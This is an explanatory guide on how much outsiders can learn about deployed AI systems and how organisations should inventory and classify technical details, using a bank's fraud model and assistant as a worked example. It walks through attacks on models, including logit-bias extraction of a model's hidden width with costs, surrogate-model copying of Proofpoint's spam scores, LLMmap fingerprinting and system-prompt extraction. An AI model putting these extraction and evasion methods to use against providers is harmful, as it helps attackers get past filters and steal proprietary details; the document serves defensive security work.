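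It is harder to judge how much attackers learn each time. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought that Swire had underrated this difficulty, and that defenders who underestimate what attackers learn make bad decisions because they expect attacks to take weeks. Swire agreed that the amount was often hard to estimate. Attackers can learn even from a chatbot's refusal, since it shows that something in the message set off a defence. The operator may also not notice that attackers are learning. Aitel objected to Swire's comparisons with physical security by asking whether people would know if they had been hacked that day, as they would if someone had stolen their chair.

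The operator of a hosted AI system has more to gain from hiding its rules for reviewing accounts than its rules for blocking messages. An attacker can tell when a filter blocks a message, but may not notice when a program marks the account for later review, just as a burglar may pass a hidden camera several times without learning anything. However, if the operator closes an account seconds after a suspicious prompt, the attacker can guess the rule. Waiting a few days would hide the rule better but would let the attacker continue in the meantime.

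OWASP also recommends honeypots, which are fake assets that an organisation exposes on purpose to detect or catch attackers. One example is documentation that seems to have leaked by accident and directs the reader to a decoy. This defence relies on secrecy because it only works on people who don't know that the decoy is fake.

Attackers can share what they learn almost instantly. Swire compared them to video game players, who post complete solutions online soon after a game comes out. But the security experts he interviewed said that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were beginners following a script and didn't know what to do if a step failed, though today they could ask an AI model for help.

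The operator's main advantage is that it can change a hosted system for everyone at once. According to Swire, changing a defence unpredictably makes a repeated attack more like a first attack. He suggested that companies might ship software in five, fifty or five million slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy would not necessarily work on the next. Such variation is less promising for AI models, because attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data.

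Disclosure also helps defend a hosted model less than it helps defend a program with thousands of independent users. Swire found that disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties run the system and nobody can notify only the friendly ones or make them install a fix. The operator of a hosted model can install the fix itself, although outsiders may still find flaws that its staff missed.

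A hosted model is more like a firewall than a military base, in that its blocking rules probably won't stay secret for long from someone who keeps probing. Review rules and internal test reports can stay secret longer because the model's answers don't normally reveal them.

### Choosing technology that attackers don't know

OWASP's advice to consider less familiar technology when choosing a model makes some sense. Criminals who write an attack for the most popular model may not bother to adapt it for a rare one. Swire made a similar argument from biology. Sexual reproduction mixes genes, so a virus perfectly suited to a parent may fail against the child. This benefit comes from being different, so some of it remains even if everybody knows what the company uses.

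Choosing a rare model means relying on technology that fewer people have tested. Buyers can learn what to defend against from the many published attacks on a popular model, but a rare one may have none simply because nobody has looked. The company's own engineers will also know it less well and may make mistakes in setting it up. Kerckhoffs complained that the French army's schools were teaching ciphers that an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and he blamed this partly on the lack of serious published work on codebreaking.

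The protection is also hard to renew, because the company cannot quickly switch to another architecture if attackers become familiar with the one it uses. Hiding an architecture also often does little against an attacker who has similar training data. Unfamiliarity is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between two equally well-tested models, but a poor reason to choose the less tested one. A small, inexpensive departure from standard practice, such as an unusual way of resizing images before classification, may give some of the same benefit with less risk, provided that the company tests that as well.

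### A working rule

An organisation can reconcile most of these arguments by designing and testing its system as if attackers knew every technical detail, then keeping the details confidential but relying on that secrecy only to make attacks harder. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this. Petitcolas, who put the 1883 article online, explains that the principle does not necessarily mean the method should be public, only that its designers should treat it as public while they create it.

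The marketplace that screens photographs for counterfeit handbags would give its testers the name of the base model, the image size and the 0.7 threshold. If their altered photographs got past the filter, it would add another check, such as having staff inspect a random sample of bags before delivery. It would not approve the filter on the grounds that outsiders don't know the threshold. It would still remove the threshold from the conference slides, since that takes almost no effort and makes the counterfeiter do more work.

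Strict supporters of open design would reject the second half of the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the design should not be secret, and a company that hides it loses outside reviewers even if its own testers have every document. Swire adds that government agencies and firms with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society, which is a reason to distrust the company's judgement.

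People who run fraud or malware detection may reject the first half. If every available filter fails against a fully informed attacker, the test doesn't help them choose between filters, and secrecy may provide much of their protection. Financial Cryptography (2004), a blog by practitioners, remarked that plenty of systems deliver security through obscurity, and that the skill is knowing when to break the principles. This objection is strongest where attacks are frequent and each does little damage, as with card fraud, because stopping most of them is a good result. It is much weaker where one success would be a disaster, because an attacker delayed by a month may still succeed.

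## Finding out what outsiders can already learn

Before an organisation decides which details to keep confidential, it needs to find out what outsiders can already learn, because it gains nothing by guarding a detail that anyone can look up. It can do this by examining its own system from outside. A detail is recoverable if an outsider can work it out from public material or from the product's behaviour.

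The reviewer should be someone who did not build the system, because an engineer who knows the answer can't easily judge whether a vague sentence in a blog post gives it away. The reviewer works from an ordinary internet connection, without a staff login, and has perhaps two days for each of two passes. An AI agent can do much of the searching, and an attacker would probably use one too.

The review starts with public material and then moves to the product, because documents suggest what to look for in the product. The researchers who got past Cylance's malware detector followed the same order, starting with talks and patents before turning to the product's logs.

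### The first pass: public material

| Where to look | What it typically reveals | What to note |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | Architecture, datasets, training settings and test results | Whether the product still uses the method |
| Engineering blogs | The base model, the software around it and how the two connect | The date, and the version that the post describes |
| Conference talks | System diagrams, thresholds, and answers to the audience's questions | The slide number, or the minute in the recording |
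| Job adverts | Tools and models that the team uses or plans to adopt | The full text, since adverts soon disappear but copies remain |
| Staff profiles | Who works on the product, and on what | The role and the fact revealed, without unnecessary personal data |
| Code repositories | Configuration files, prompts, test cases and old versions of deleted files | The file and the exact version |
| Package registries | Software libraries that the organisation publishes, and what they depend on | The package name and version number |
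| Supplier announcements | Whose model, filter or hosting the organisation buys | Whether the contract lets the organisation object |
| Open storage | Datasets, model files and logs | The address, which the reviewer should report at once as a possible leak |

Papers reveal a lot because, as MITRE points out, researchers often describe every aspect of a method so that others can reproduce it. Preprints also show fairly soon what an organisation's researchers are working on. But a paper may describe a prototype that never became a product, so the reviewer has to check whether the information is still true.

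Files probably deserve more of the reviewer's time than articles. MITRE, which grades attack techniques by maturity, rates collecting public AI files as "realized" but searching technical blogs only as "feasible". In April 2026 it added an entry for the configuration files of AI agents, which can contain the system prompt, the list of tools and sometimes the passwords for outside services. Deleting such a file from a public repository may still leave its contents exposed, because the repository normally keeps earlier versions.

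If the organisation hosts a public dataset or model on its own servers, it may also have records of who has downloaded it. The reviewer should ask for them. They may show that the file has already spread, but they can't show what visitors did with it.

Reviewers also need to combine their findings. A job advert might require experience with a certain family of models, an engineer's profile might mention fine-tuning for image checks, and a supplier might name the company as a customer. None of these identifies the product's model, but together they could narrow the possibilities to two or three.

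For each finding, the reviewer records the detail, its source, a saved copy, the date, the time it took to find, how certain they are and whether the organisation could still remove the detail. For the marketplace that screens photographs of handbags, an entry might read: "Listings blocked above 0.7. Slide 14 of last year's conference talk. Found in 20 minutes. Certain. Two other sites have copies of the slides, so taking down the original would not remove the detail."

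### The second pass: the product

In the second pass, the reviewer uses the product with one account of each type the organisation offers. Developer accounts need particular attention because they often provide more detailed output than the public website. If the product depends on another company's model or filter, the reviewer should get that company's permission before any intensive testing.

Each answer from a product can help an outsider narrow down which system produced it, and a more detailed answer can narrow the possibilities further. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and carries up to 6.7 bits, and one with six decimal places carries up to 20. An outsider might therefore need twenty yes-or-no answers to learn as much as a single six-decimal score can reveal.

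The organisation can find most of these leaks without attacking its own systems. Its engineers can list every field the product sends out, and the reviewer can ask who needs each one.

### Scores: the Proofpoint case

An outsider who collects enough inputs and their scores can train a surrogate model on them. Will Pearce and Nick Landers did this with Proofpoint's commercial email filter, which wrote its spam scores into message headers, the lines of technical information that email programs normally hide. They presented the work at a security conference in 2019 and released the code for collecting scored emails and building a copy of the scoring model (Pearce and Landers, 2019, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*).

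The flaw has an entry in the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that would get favourable scores.

Proofpoint disputed how much this mattered. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient.

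These are good reasons to think that a copy would be less useful and would go out of date, but they don't show that nobody could make one. Neither NIST nor Proofpoint said how many specially written emails got through, so it is hard to say how serious the flaw was in practice.

The scores got out when people wrote to addresses that didn't exist and some customers' mail servers returned the messages with the scores still in their headers. Proofpoint recommended that customers have the filter check recipients' addresses first. They could also switch off the score header, which they used mainly to see the results in other systems, without losing any core function. A reviewer should therefore check bounced emails, exported files and automatic notifications as well as the main screen.

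### Token probabilities and the width of a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these logits into probabilities. Some providers let developers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used such output to find the hidden dimension of several commercial models. The hidden dimension, or width, is the number of values in the model's internal summary of the text just before it calculates the logits. Wider models usually have more parameters. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's size, citing competition and safety.

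The last step of the calculation is a matrix multiplication:

logits = W × x

Here x is the internal summary, a list of h numbers, and W is a table of parameters with h columns and one row for each token. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually only a few thousand.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), so an internal summary (a, b) produces the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). Three prompts with the summaries (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5) produce:

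- (1, 2, 3, 0)
- (3, 1, 4, 5)
- (5, 5, 10, 5)

An outsider sees only these lists of four numbers. But the third list is twice the first plus the second, and every further prompt will produce a mixture of the first two. The rank of a collection of lists is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank stays at 2, the hidden dimension, however many prompts the outsider sends.

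The rank can never be more than h, and after enough prompts it equals h unless the model leaves some of its dimensions unused. Computers round their results, so no list is an exact mixture of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where they suddenly drop almost to zero. On five of six open models, the answer was within 1 of the true width. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method found 757 dimensions instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757.

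Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial provider that showed users all the logits. But OpenAI and Google let developers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. By combining this setting with the probabilities of the most likely tokens, an attacker could work out all the logits. The table shows what the attack cost on OpenAI models that were available in January 2024.

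| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The attack was cheap, but finding the dimension took up to 2 million queries for ada and up to 40 million for each of the GPT-3.5 models. A provider that monitors usage would have a good chance of noticing that many queries.

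Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of the model. The experiments on image classifiers and the wine model suggest that knowing an architecture often helps attackers only a little. Carlini and colleagues' result matters mainly because it proves that outsiders can learn a number from a company's product even when the company leaves it out of every document.

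Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. But they put the model's width at about 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the result too high. From this they inferred that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters at a time, as most known models of that width do. The parameter count is much less certain than the width, which was itself partly a guess.

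Outsiders can also tell from the outputs when a provider has changed something. If the logits change but remain mixtures of the same basic lists, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Finlayson and colleagues welcomed this because customers could catch unannounced changes. They saw no need for providers to alter their interfaces.

Providers changed their APIs after Carlini's team notified the affected companies in December 2023, according to the team's blog post, which has the same title as its paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google restricted requests that combined logit bias with probabilities, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. These changes made the attack considerably more expensive but did not rule it out. Anthropic's models had not been vulnerable because the company had never offered logit bias. The prices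 in the table are therefore historical and are not a sound basis for estimating the cost of attacking a current model.

### Recognising a model from its answers

A product that shows only text can still reveal which model it runs on, though asking it directly doesn't work well. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested 42 models and found only one that correctly gave its exact version. Several answered that they were ChatGPT or another OpenAI model, usually because their makers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models.

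LLMmap is a program that identifies the model behind a product by sending it a few questions and passing the answers to a small classifier. A question is useful if different models answer it differently but each model answers it in much the same way whatever its system prompt. Questions about a model's own training work well even when the answers are false, because different models tend to give different false answers. Refusals are also useful, because models phrase them differently and refuse under almost any system prompt.

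With eight questions, LLMmap identified the right model out of the 42 in 95.3% of tests, compared with about 2.4% for a random guess. Three questions were enough for 90%. The tests used system prompts and other settings that differed from those in the classifier's training. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which LLMmap tended to confuse with a fine-tuned version of the same model. That mistake might matter little to an attacker, since weaknesses often survive fine-tuning.

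The classifier can also recognise a model that it did not train on if someone has added a sample of that model's answers to its database. Its accuracy in these cases was 81%.

The researchers presented LLMmap at a leading security conference in 2025, but they tested it on models from 2024 or earlier and on simulated products that they ran themselves. Real products may be harder to identify, particularly those that send different questions to different models.

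Once attackers know which model a product uses, they can prepare attacks without leaving traces in the product's logs. Even if the model is closed, they can test attacks through its provider's interface. If LLMmap works as well on real products as it did in tests, eight messages are enough to identify the model and gain the advantage that Tan and colleagues measured for attackers who know the base model.

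### System prompts

A language model has to read its system prompt to follow it, and it may repeat anything it reads. According to *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks*, a trade-press article from SC Media, no method is guaranteed to make a language model keep secrets. A configuration file in a public repository can also expose the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues mention earlier research that reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's outputs.

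According to SC Media, OWASP advises organisations to protect the system prompt as carefully as an access key. But OWASP considers the most important defence to be keeping sensitive information, such as access keys, from reaching the model at all. The two pieces of advice seem to conflict, and the second is safer to rely on. An organisation can reasonably try to keep its prompt private, as long as nothing in it would cause serious harm if leaked.

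Permissions should not depend on the prompt either. Suppose a shop's assistant has the instruction "never offer more than 15% off". A customer who sees it learns the largest discount to ask for, and one who gets the model to ignore it gets a bigger discount. If the checkout software rejects any discount above 15%, the customer still learns the limit but cannot exceed it.

MITRE suggests instructing the model not to reveal its prompt and scanning its answers for passages from the prompt. Both should stop casual attempts to extract it, but a scanner will find an exact copy much more easily than a summary or a translation.

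The reviewer can assess the prompt by getting the text from the engineers and asking what would happen if a newspaper printed it. This is quicker than extracting the prompt.

### Errors, timing and code on the user's device

Error messages reveal information about a system when different causes produce different messages. If some requests get "blocked by content policy" and others get an apology in the model's usual style, a user can tell which ones a filter stopped and which ones the model refused. A message stating the maximum input length may rule out many of the models the system could be using.

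Web servers send response headers with each answer, much like the headers of an email. These headers may include the name of the server software, the version of the model or how many queries the user has left. Most people never see them, but any browser can display them.

Response times can reveal how a system works because different kinds of work take different amounts of time. If answers normally take two seconds but some refusals arrive almost instantly, a filter probably rejected those messages before they reached the model. Carlini and colleagues, who did not use timing themselves, cite earlier work showing that an attacker with a program on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. Few attackers can run a program on the same server as a hosted model, and internet delays hide small differences in timing.

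A browser has to download any code it runs, so users can read whatever that code contains, including prompt templates, filter rules and the addresses of internal services. Developers can scramble the code, but this only slows readers down.

A model that runs on a phone or camera is even harder to keep secret, because the customer has the file. Someone who can open it has both the architecture and the parameters and can carry out white-box attacks. OWASP lists possible protections including obfuscation, encryption and trusted execution environments (sealed-off areas of a processor). Encryption protects the stored file, but the device has to decrypt the model to use it. Without a sealed-off area, a skilled owner may be able to copy the model then.

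### Countermeasures and what they cost

| Measure | What it costs users | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary scores and headers | Administrators have less information when something goes wrong | The product's decisions, which attackers can still collect |
| Round the scores | Users can't distinguish close cases | Enough to train a surrogate model, with more queries |
| Give the same message for every error | Honest users don't know what to correct | Differences in timing |
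| Delay fast answers to match slow ones | The product feels slower | Everything in the answers themselves |
| Limit the number of queries | Heavy users have to wait | Anything that a few queries can reveal |
| Remove logit bias | Developers lose a way to control the text | The wording of the answers, which may identify the model |

Removing a field often does little or no harm, for example when it exists only because a developer once found it useful. Uniform error messages cause more trouble, because someone whose harmless request fails will either give up or contact support. One compromise is to show the user a reference number and keep the explanation in an internal log.

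Restrictions on output often make an attack more expensive without preventing it. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack cost ten times as much when users could not combine logit bias with probabilities. If a provider hid the probabilities completely but kept logit bias, an attacker could still recover the logits with about 15 times as many queries. Finlayson and colleagues add that the most expensive part of the attack only has to be done once. If somebody publishes the results, later attackers can skip it.

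Removing logit bias would stop these attacks, as far as Finlayson and colleagues knew. But developers use logit bias to block unwanted words and steer a model's writing. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of those uses. They also suggest adding random noise to the logits, but enough noise to stop the attack makes the model less useful.

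The researchers also proposed misleading the attacker. They added dummy dimensions to GPT-2 Small so that its width appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768, with very little effect on its predictions. This defense hides only the model's true width.

A query limit seriously hinders an attack that needs 40 million queries but does nothing to stop one that needs eight. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. To detect this, a provider has to compare queries from different users, which Carlini and colleagues consider a significant privacy risk. In March 2026, MITRE added an entry on commercial services that resell access to AI models and distribute the traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse hard to spot.

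Pasquini and colleagues tried to defend products against their own program, LLMmap. Their defence looked for answers that named the model or its maker, or that sounded like a refusal, and replaced them with a fixed sentence in some tests and an answer from a different model, chosen at random, in others. Both replacements cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but the other models' answers worked better because they misled the classifier.

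When the attacker switched to other kinds of question, the accuracy of identifying the model returned to about its previous level. The attacker could identify the model even with everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence, by sending enough of them. A product can't refuse those and remain useful. Replacing refusals also creates a safety risk, because the substitute model might answer a request that the original would have refused.

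### Why a label cannot protect a recoverable detail

A confidentiality label doesn't protect a fact that outsiders can learn from the product. If a stranger can identify the base model with eight messages, marking its name "confidential" mostly inconveniences colleagues and contractors. The label could even do harm if it leads risk assessors to assume that attackers don't know the name.

The record of the second pass should therefore include how much money, how many queries and how much skill an outsider would need to recover each detail, and whether the organisation's monitoring noticed the attempt. If a detail is easy to recover, the organisation can change the product to make recovery harder, or treat the detail as public and make sure that its defences work anyway. The asset register should also show how hard each detail is to recover, because this will affect how the organisation classifies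 it. The organisation should repeat the review whenever the product gets a new type of output or a supplier alters its interface, since either change can make details easier or harder to recover.

Even after removing the 0.7 threshold from its slides, the marketplace should record that outsiders can recover it in about seven uploads. Restricting which employees may know the number would therefore achieve very little. The marketplace would do better to look for new accounts that upload near-identical photographs of the same handbag.

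## Listing the technical details and classifying them

An outside review shows an organisation what strangers can find out about its system. The organisation also needs a list of the system's technical details, because it can't protect details it has forgotten about.

OWASP's list of AI assets is a good place to start. It includes hyperparameters and experiment records, which many asset registers leave out. It also includes validation data (examples engineers use to compare model versions), documents the system adds to the model's input, and data or models from other companies. An organisation still has to add its own filter thresholds, review rules and tool permissions.

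### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 27001 lists security controls in an annex, and ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to apply them. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27002 is ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). Control 5.9 is the inventory of information and related assets. According to ISMS.online's *Control 5.9, Inventory of Information and Other Associated Assets*, it covers the same material as two controls from the 2013 edition, one on listing assets and one on giving each asset an owner. OWASP considers that control 5.9 fully covers #DISCRETE.

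Control 5.12 requires organisations to classify information. ISO (2022) bases the classification on confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered the information without permission), availability (people can get it when they need it) and the requirements of interested parties. According to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, the guidance warns against classifying information too high or too low, and the asset's owner is responsible for classifying it correctly. Control 5.13 covers labelling. The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 5.13* explains that labels should cover every format and be easy to recognise, but an organisation may leave non-confidential material unlabelled to save effort.

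These controls apply to any kind of information. ETSI, a European standards body, has a more specific standard for AI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). Principle 5 requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and how they depend on one another. They must also have ways to track, authenticate, secure and version-control these assets.

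Under principle 8, developers must keep an audit trail of the system's design, and should record its guardrails, its likely failures and every change to its system prompts. They should also make the design documentation available to the organisations that operate the system. A developer who follows principle 8 therefore writes down much of the information an attacker would want and shares it with other organisations. This makes the inventory in principle 5 more important, because someone has to keep track of who received which documents.

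In NIST's unfinished *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply NIST's general list of security outcomes to AI. They conclude that standard practice is enough to secure an AI system for most of the entries on inventories of hardware, software and suppliers' services, though they warn that AI features inside purchased software can be hard to spot. For data inventories, they say organisations should also record changes that a program makes to the data in memory during training. Those changes may never appear in a stored dataset.

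In the row on setting priorities among assets (ID.AM-05), Megas and colleagues write that AI systems will need new classifications because resources such as training data affect how these systems work and how vulnerable they are more directly than in other software. They don't propose any classifications.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (April 2026) proposed removing the priority number that the draft gives each row, partly because priorities differ between industries, so an organisation should not build its register around those numbers. The essay also proposed replacing the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which readers had found ambiguous, with a statement that NIST had identified no considerations specific to AI. The draft received more than 1,400 comments, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gives the project's status as reviewing comments. The profile was renamed after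 an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition covers the same technologies, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports.

The same order renamed NIST's control overlays from COSAiS to COSIS. An overlay adapts NIST's large catalogue of security controls to one kind of system, and NIST does not require anyone to use it. NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January. Three of its entries bear on technical details:

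- CM-02 brings model architectures and configuration files into the baseline, the approved record of how a system is set up.
- SC-07(10) is about preventing leaks, because information about a model can lead to more sophisticated attacks.
- AC-22, which covers content that an organisation makes public, is on a list of controls that NIST may add.

The January outline has no entry for CM-08, the catalogue's control on inventories, though it assumes organisations already have a standard set of controls. NIST planned to issue the first full drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In late October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) page still had only the outline.

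### What counts as one entry

Suppose a retail bank in the EU has two million customers and two AI systems. One is a fraud-scoring model, which the bank's data scientists trained on its own payment records. The model gives every payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The bank blocks payments that score above 850. It lets payments that score between 600 and 850 go through, but an investigator looks at the account within a day without the customer knowing.

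The other system is an assistant in the bank's app, built on a language model that the bank rents from a supplier. It can answer questions, look up the logged-in customer's balance, and freeze a lost card, but it cannot move money.

Each entry in the bank's register should be a fact, or a small group of facts that have the same owner, go to the same people and change at the same time. A file usually makes a poor entry because the same fact may sit in a dozen files. In a standard on marking documents, ISO (2023) uses the term "information asset" for information that people can understand and share, whatever its medium or format. If the bank made "fraud model documentation" a single entry, the name of the algorithm would get the same protection as the list of frauds that the model misses. One entry for all the training settings is about right, because the register would be too hard to keep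 up to date if every hyperparameter had its own.

Here is how the bank might fill in the entry for its review rule, which sends payments between 600 and 850 to an investigator.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Fraud review rule, version 9 |
| Owner | Head of fraud operations |
| Main location | Configuration file of the payment system |
| Known copies | Investigators' manual, test system, one set of slides for the board |
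| Suppliers who hold it | The company that maintains the investigators' case software |
| Who can read it | 60 investigators, 8 engineers, 2 auditors |
| Depends on | Fraud model, version 5 |
| Replacement time | One week, including tests |
| Recoverability | Needs inside access, according to the last outside review |
| Level and reason | Restricted, because it shows how to avoid investigation |
| Next review | In six months, or when the fraud model changes |

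The entry doesn't contain the numbers 600 and 850. They aren't needed there, and a register that gave the value of every detail would be very useful to an attacker. The "depends on" field records the links between assets that ETSI asks for. It matters here because a new model might give the same payment a different score, so the bank would have to set the review rule again.

To compile the register, someone from the security team and an engineer can follow one payment through the system. At each step, they ask which settings the software uses, where those settings are recorded and who chose them. They then do the same for the training process and for one conversation with the assistant. This usually reveals undocumented details, such as a rule an engineer added during an incident and never removed.

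The bank could check its work against a list from NIST. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session in May proposed minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, a list of the parts that make up an AI product. The candidates include the architecture, hyperparameters, sources of training data, system prompts, document collections, outside services and test results. Some people who commented on the profile thought the standards and tools for such lists were too immature to include, but that matters less if the bank is only checking for omissions.

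### Finding unrecorded copies

The main copy of a technical detail is usually easy to find because the system needs that copy to run. Other copies build up as people work. A data scientist's notebook, a file that combines code, results and comments, may still contain the output of an experiment its author has forgotten. Experiment trackers automatically record the settings and results of every training run, so one login may give access to several years of work. Engineers also paste prompts into chat channels when they ask colleagues for help.

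The most practical way to find these copies is to search for distinctive text. A feature name such as "days_since_new_payee" probably appears only where somebody has copied part of the fraud model, whereas the number 850 appears in thousands of unrelated files. An odd sentence from the system prompt works as well as a feature name. Whoever runs the search should use a fragment rather than the full text, because many search tools log queries and the log would then contain another unrecorded copy.

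A text search will miss screenshots, paraphrases and handwritten notes, so the bank should also ask people where they keep technical details, particularly anyone about to leave or change teams. People are more likely to answer honestly if the purpose is to tidy up and not to punish them.

Depending on the product, an AI coding or office assistant used by staff may keep past conversations, notes that it reuses in later sessions, and a searchable index of connected files. An administrator should inspect the stored notes and conversations directly, because a language model can leave things out or make them up when asked what it remembers. If a supplier stores them, the register should list the supplier as a holder of whatever staff have typed in, and the bank needs to check how long the supplier keeps it.

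The owner decides whether to delete, move or record each copy. Recording every file separately would be impractical in a large team, so a single entry such as "Notebooks on the fraud team's server, open to 14 people" is enough if somebody controls access to the server.

The bank should update the register whenever it releases a new version of either system, changes a supplier or gives another team access. It should also record small changes. NIST points out that minor changes to a predictive model's configuration can significantly alter its behaviour, and ETSI requires organisations to deal with any security risks that arise when somebody adds or changes a setting. The easiest way to keep the register current is to have engineers confirm the relevant entries as part of the release process, before a new version goes live. A full check once a year should catch most of what they miss.

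### Four levels and five questions

ISO leaves organisations to choose their own classification levels. Four are enough for technical details:

- Public: anyone may know the detail.
- Internal: any member of staff may know it. A leak would help attackers little, or outsiders could easily find the detail anyway.
- Confidential: only the teams that work with the detail may know it. A leak would make attacks easier or more damaging.
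- Restricted: only named people may know it. A leak would make a very damaging attack much easier.

Five questions assign the level. Four of them get a score from 0 to 2.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from knowledge: how much more often would attacks succeed? | Hardly at all | Somewhat | Much more |
| Harm if known: how bad is the worst attack that the detail would help? | Minor | Serious | Severe |
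| Recoverability: what would an outsider need to work the detail out? | A day and an ordinary account | Weeks, or so many queries that the bank would probably notice | Inside access |
| Replacement time: how soon could the organisation change the detail? | Within a day | Within a month | Later |

The fifth question is whether the organisation has a duty to disclose the detail. The owner then works out the level like this:

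1. Multiply gain by harm. A result of 0 means Internal, 1 or 2 means Confidential, and 4 means Restricted.
2. If recoverability is 0, lower the level to Internal.
3. If replacement time is 0, lower the level by one step, but not below Internal.
4. If the organisation has to tell the public, make the detail Public. If it only has to tell certain people, such as a regulator, keep the level and add them to the list of readers.

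An organisation may also choose to publish a detail it has no duty to disclose, but a person should make that decision rather than leave it to a formula.

The rule multiplies gain by harm because a detail that gives attackers no advantage doesn't need protection, however harmful the attack. Adding the two scores could still give such a detail a high score. A very short replacement time lowers the classification level, since the organisation can make a leaked copy out of date by the next day, but a long one doesn't raise it.

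Gain is the hardest score to choose, because nobody has published measurements for most written details. One test is to ask engineers to describe a specific step in an attack that the detail would make easier. If they can't think of one, the score is 0, and the register should mark it as an estimate. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, since attackers may think of a step the engineers missed. Giving every unmeasured detail a 1 would be more cautious, but nearly all of them would then start at Confidential.

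The levels deal only with confidentiality. The bank's system prompt may need little secrecy, but someone who could secretly rewrite it could do a lot of damage. The register therefore needs a separate rating for integrity, which will often be higher.

### The bank's register

The table gives the bank's scores for eleven details. "Recovery" and "replacement" stand for recoverability and replacement time.

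| Detail | Gain | Harm | Recovery | Replacement | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of fraud model (a large set of decision trees) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Internal |
| The fraud model's 140 input features | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Restricted |
| Hyperparameters | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Internal |
| Experiment log | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Restricted |
| Threshold for blocking payments | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Confidential |
| Review rule | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Restricted |
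| The fact that the assistant is an AI system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Public |
| Name of the assistant's base model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Internal |
| System prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Internal |
| The assistant's tools and their permissions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Confidential |
| Security test report on the assistant | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Restricted |

The assistant's status as an AI system is Public because the EU's AI Act requires the bank to tell customers that they are dealing with one. An outsider could probably discover the base model's name with a few questions, so the name drops from Confidential to Internal.

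The hyperparameters and the experiment log are classified two levels apart, though they are often stored in the same experiment tracker. The hyperparameters alone would hardly help a fraudster, but the log also records which kinds of fraud each version of the model failed to catch, and some of those weaknesses remain. If the tracker can't show the hyperparameters without the log, the bank has to treat the whole tracker as Restricted.

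The feature list gets a 2 for gain partly because, in the dishonest winery experiment, knowing the right measurements mattered much more than knowing the architecture. This is weak evidence from a tiny model. The bank's investigators have a better reason: a fraudster who knows that the model looks at how long ago a customer added a payee can wait before sending money to a new one.

The engineers gave the blocking threshold 0 for replacement time, which would have made it Internal, because they can change the number in a minute. The fraud team objected that a lower threshold would block more honest customers and a higher one would let more fraud through. Finding another number that works takes about a week of tests, so the score went up to 1. Replacement time should always include the time needed to check that the replacement works.

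The system prompt was difficult to classify for a different reason. Most of it describes the assistant's tone and the questions it may answer, and a determined customer could probably extract it. But one paragraph told the assistant to pass a conversation to a person if the caller might be a scammer using somebody else's phone, and it listed twelve signs of this, which a scammer who read them would know to avoid.

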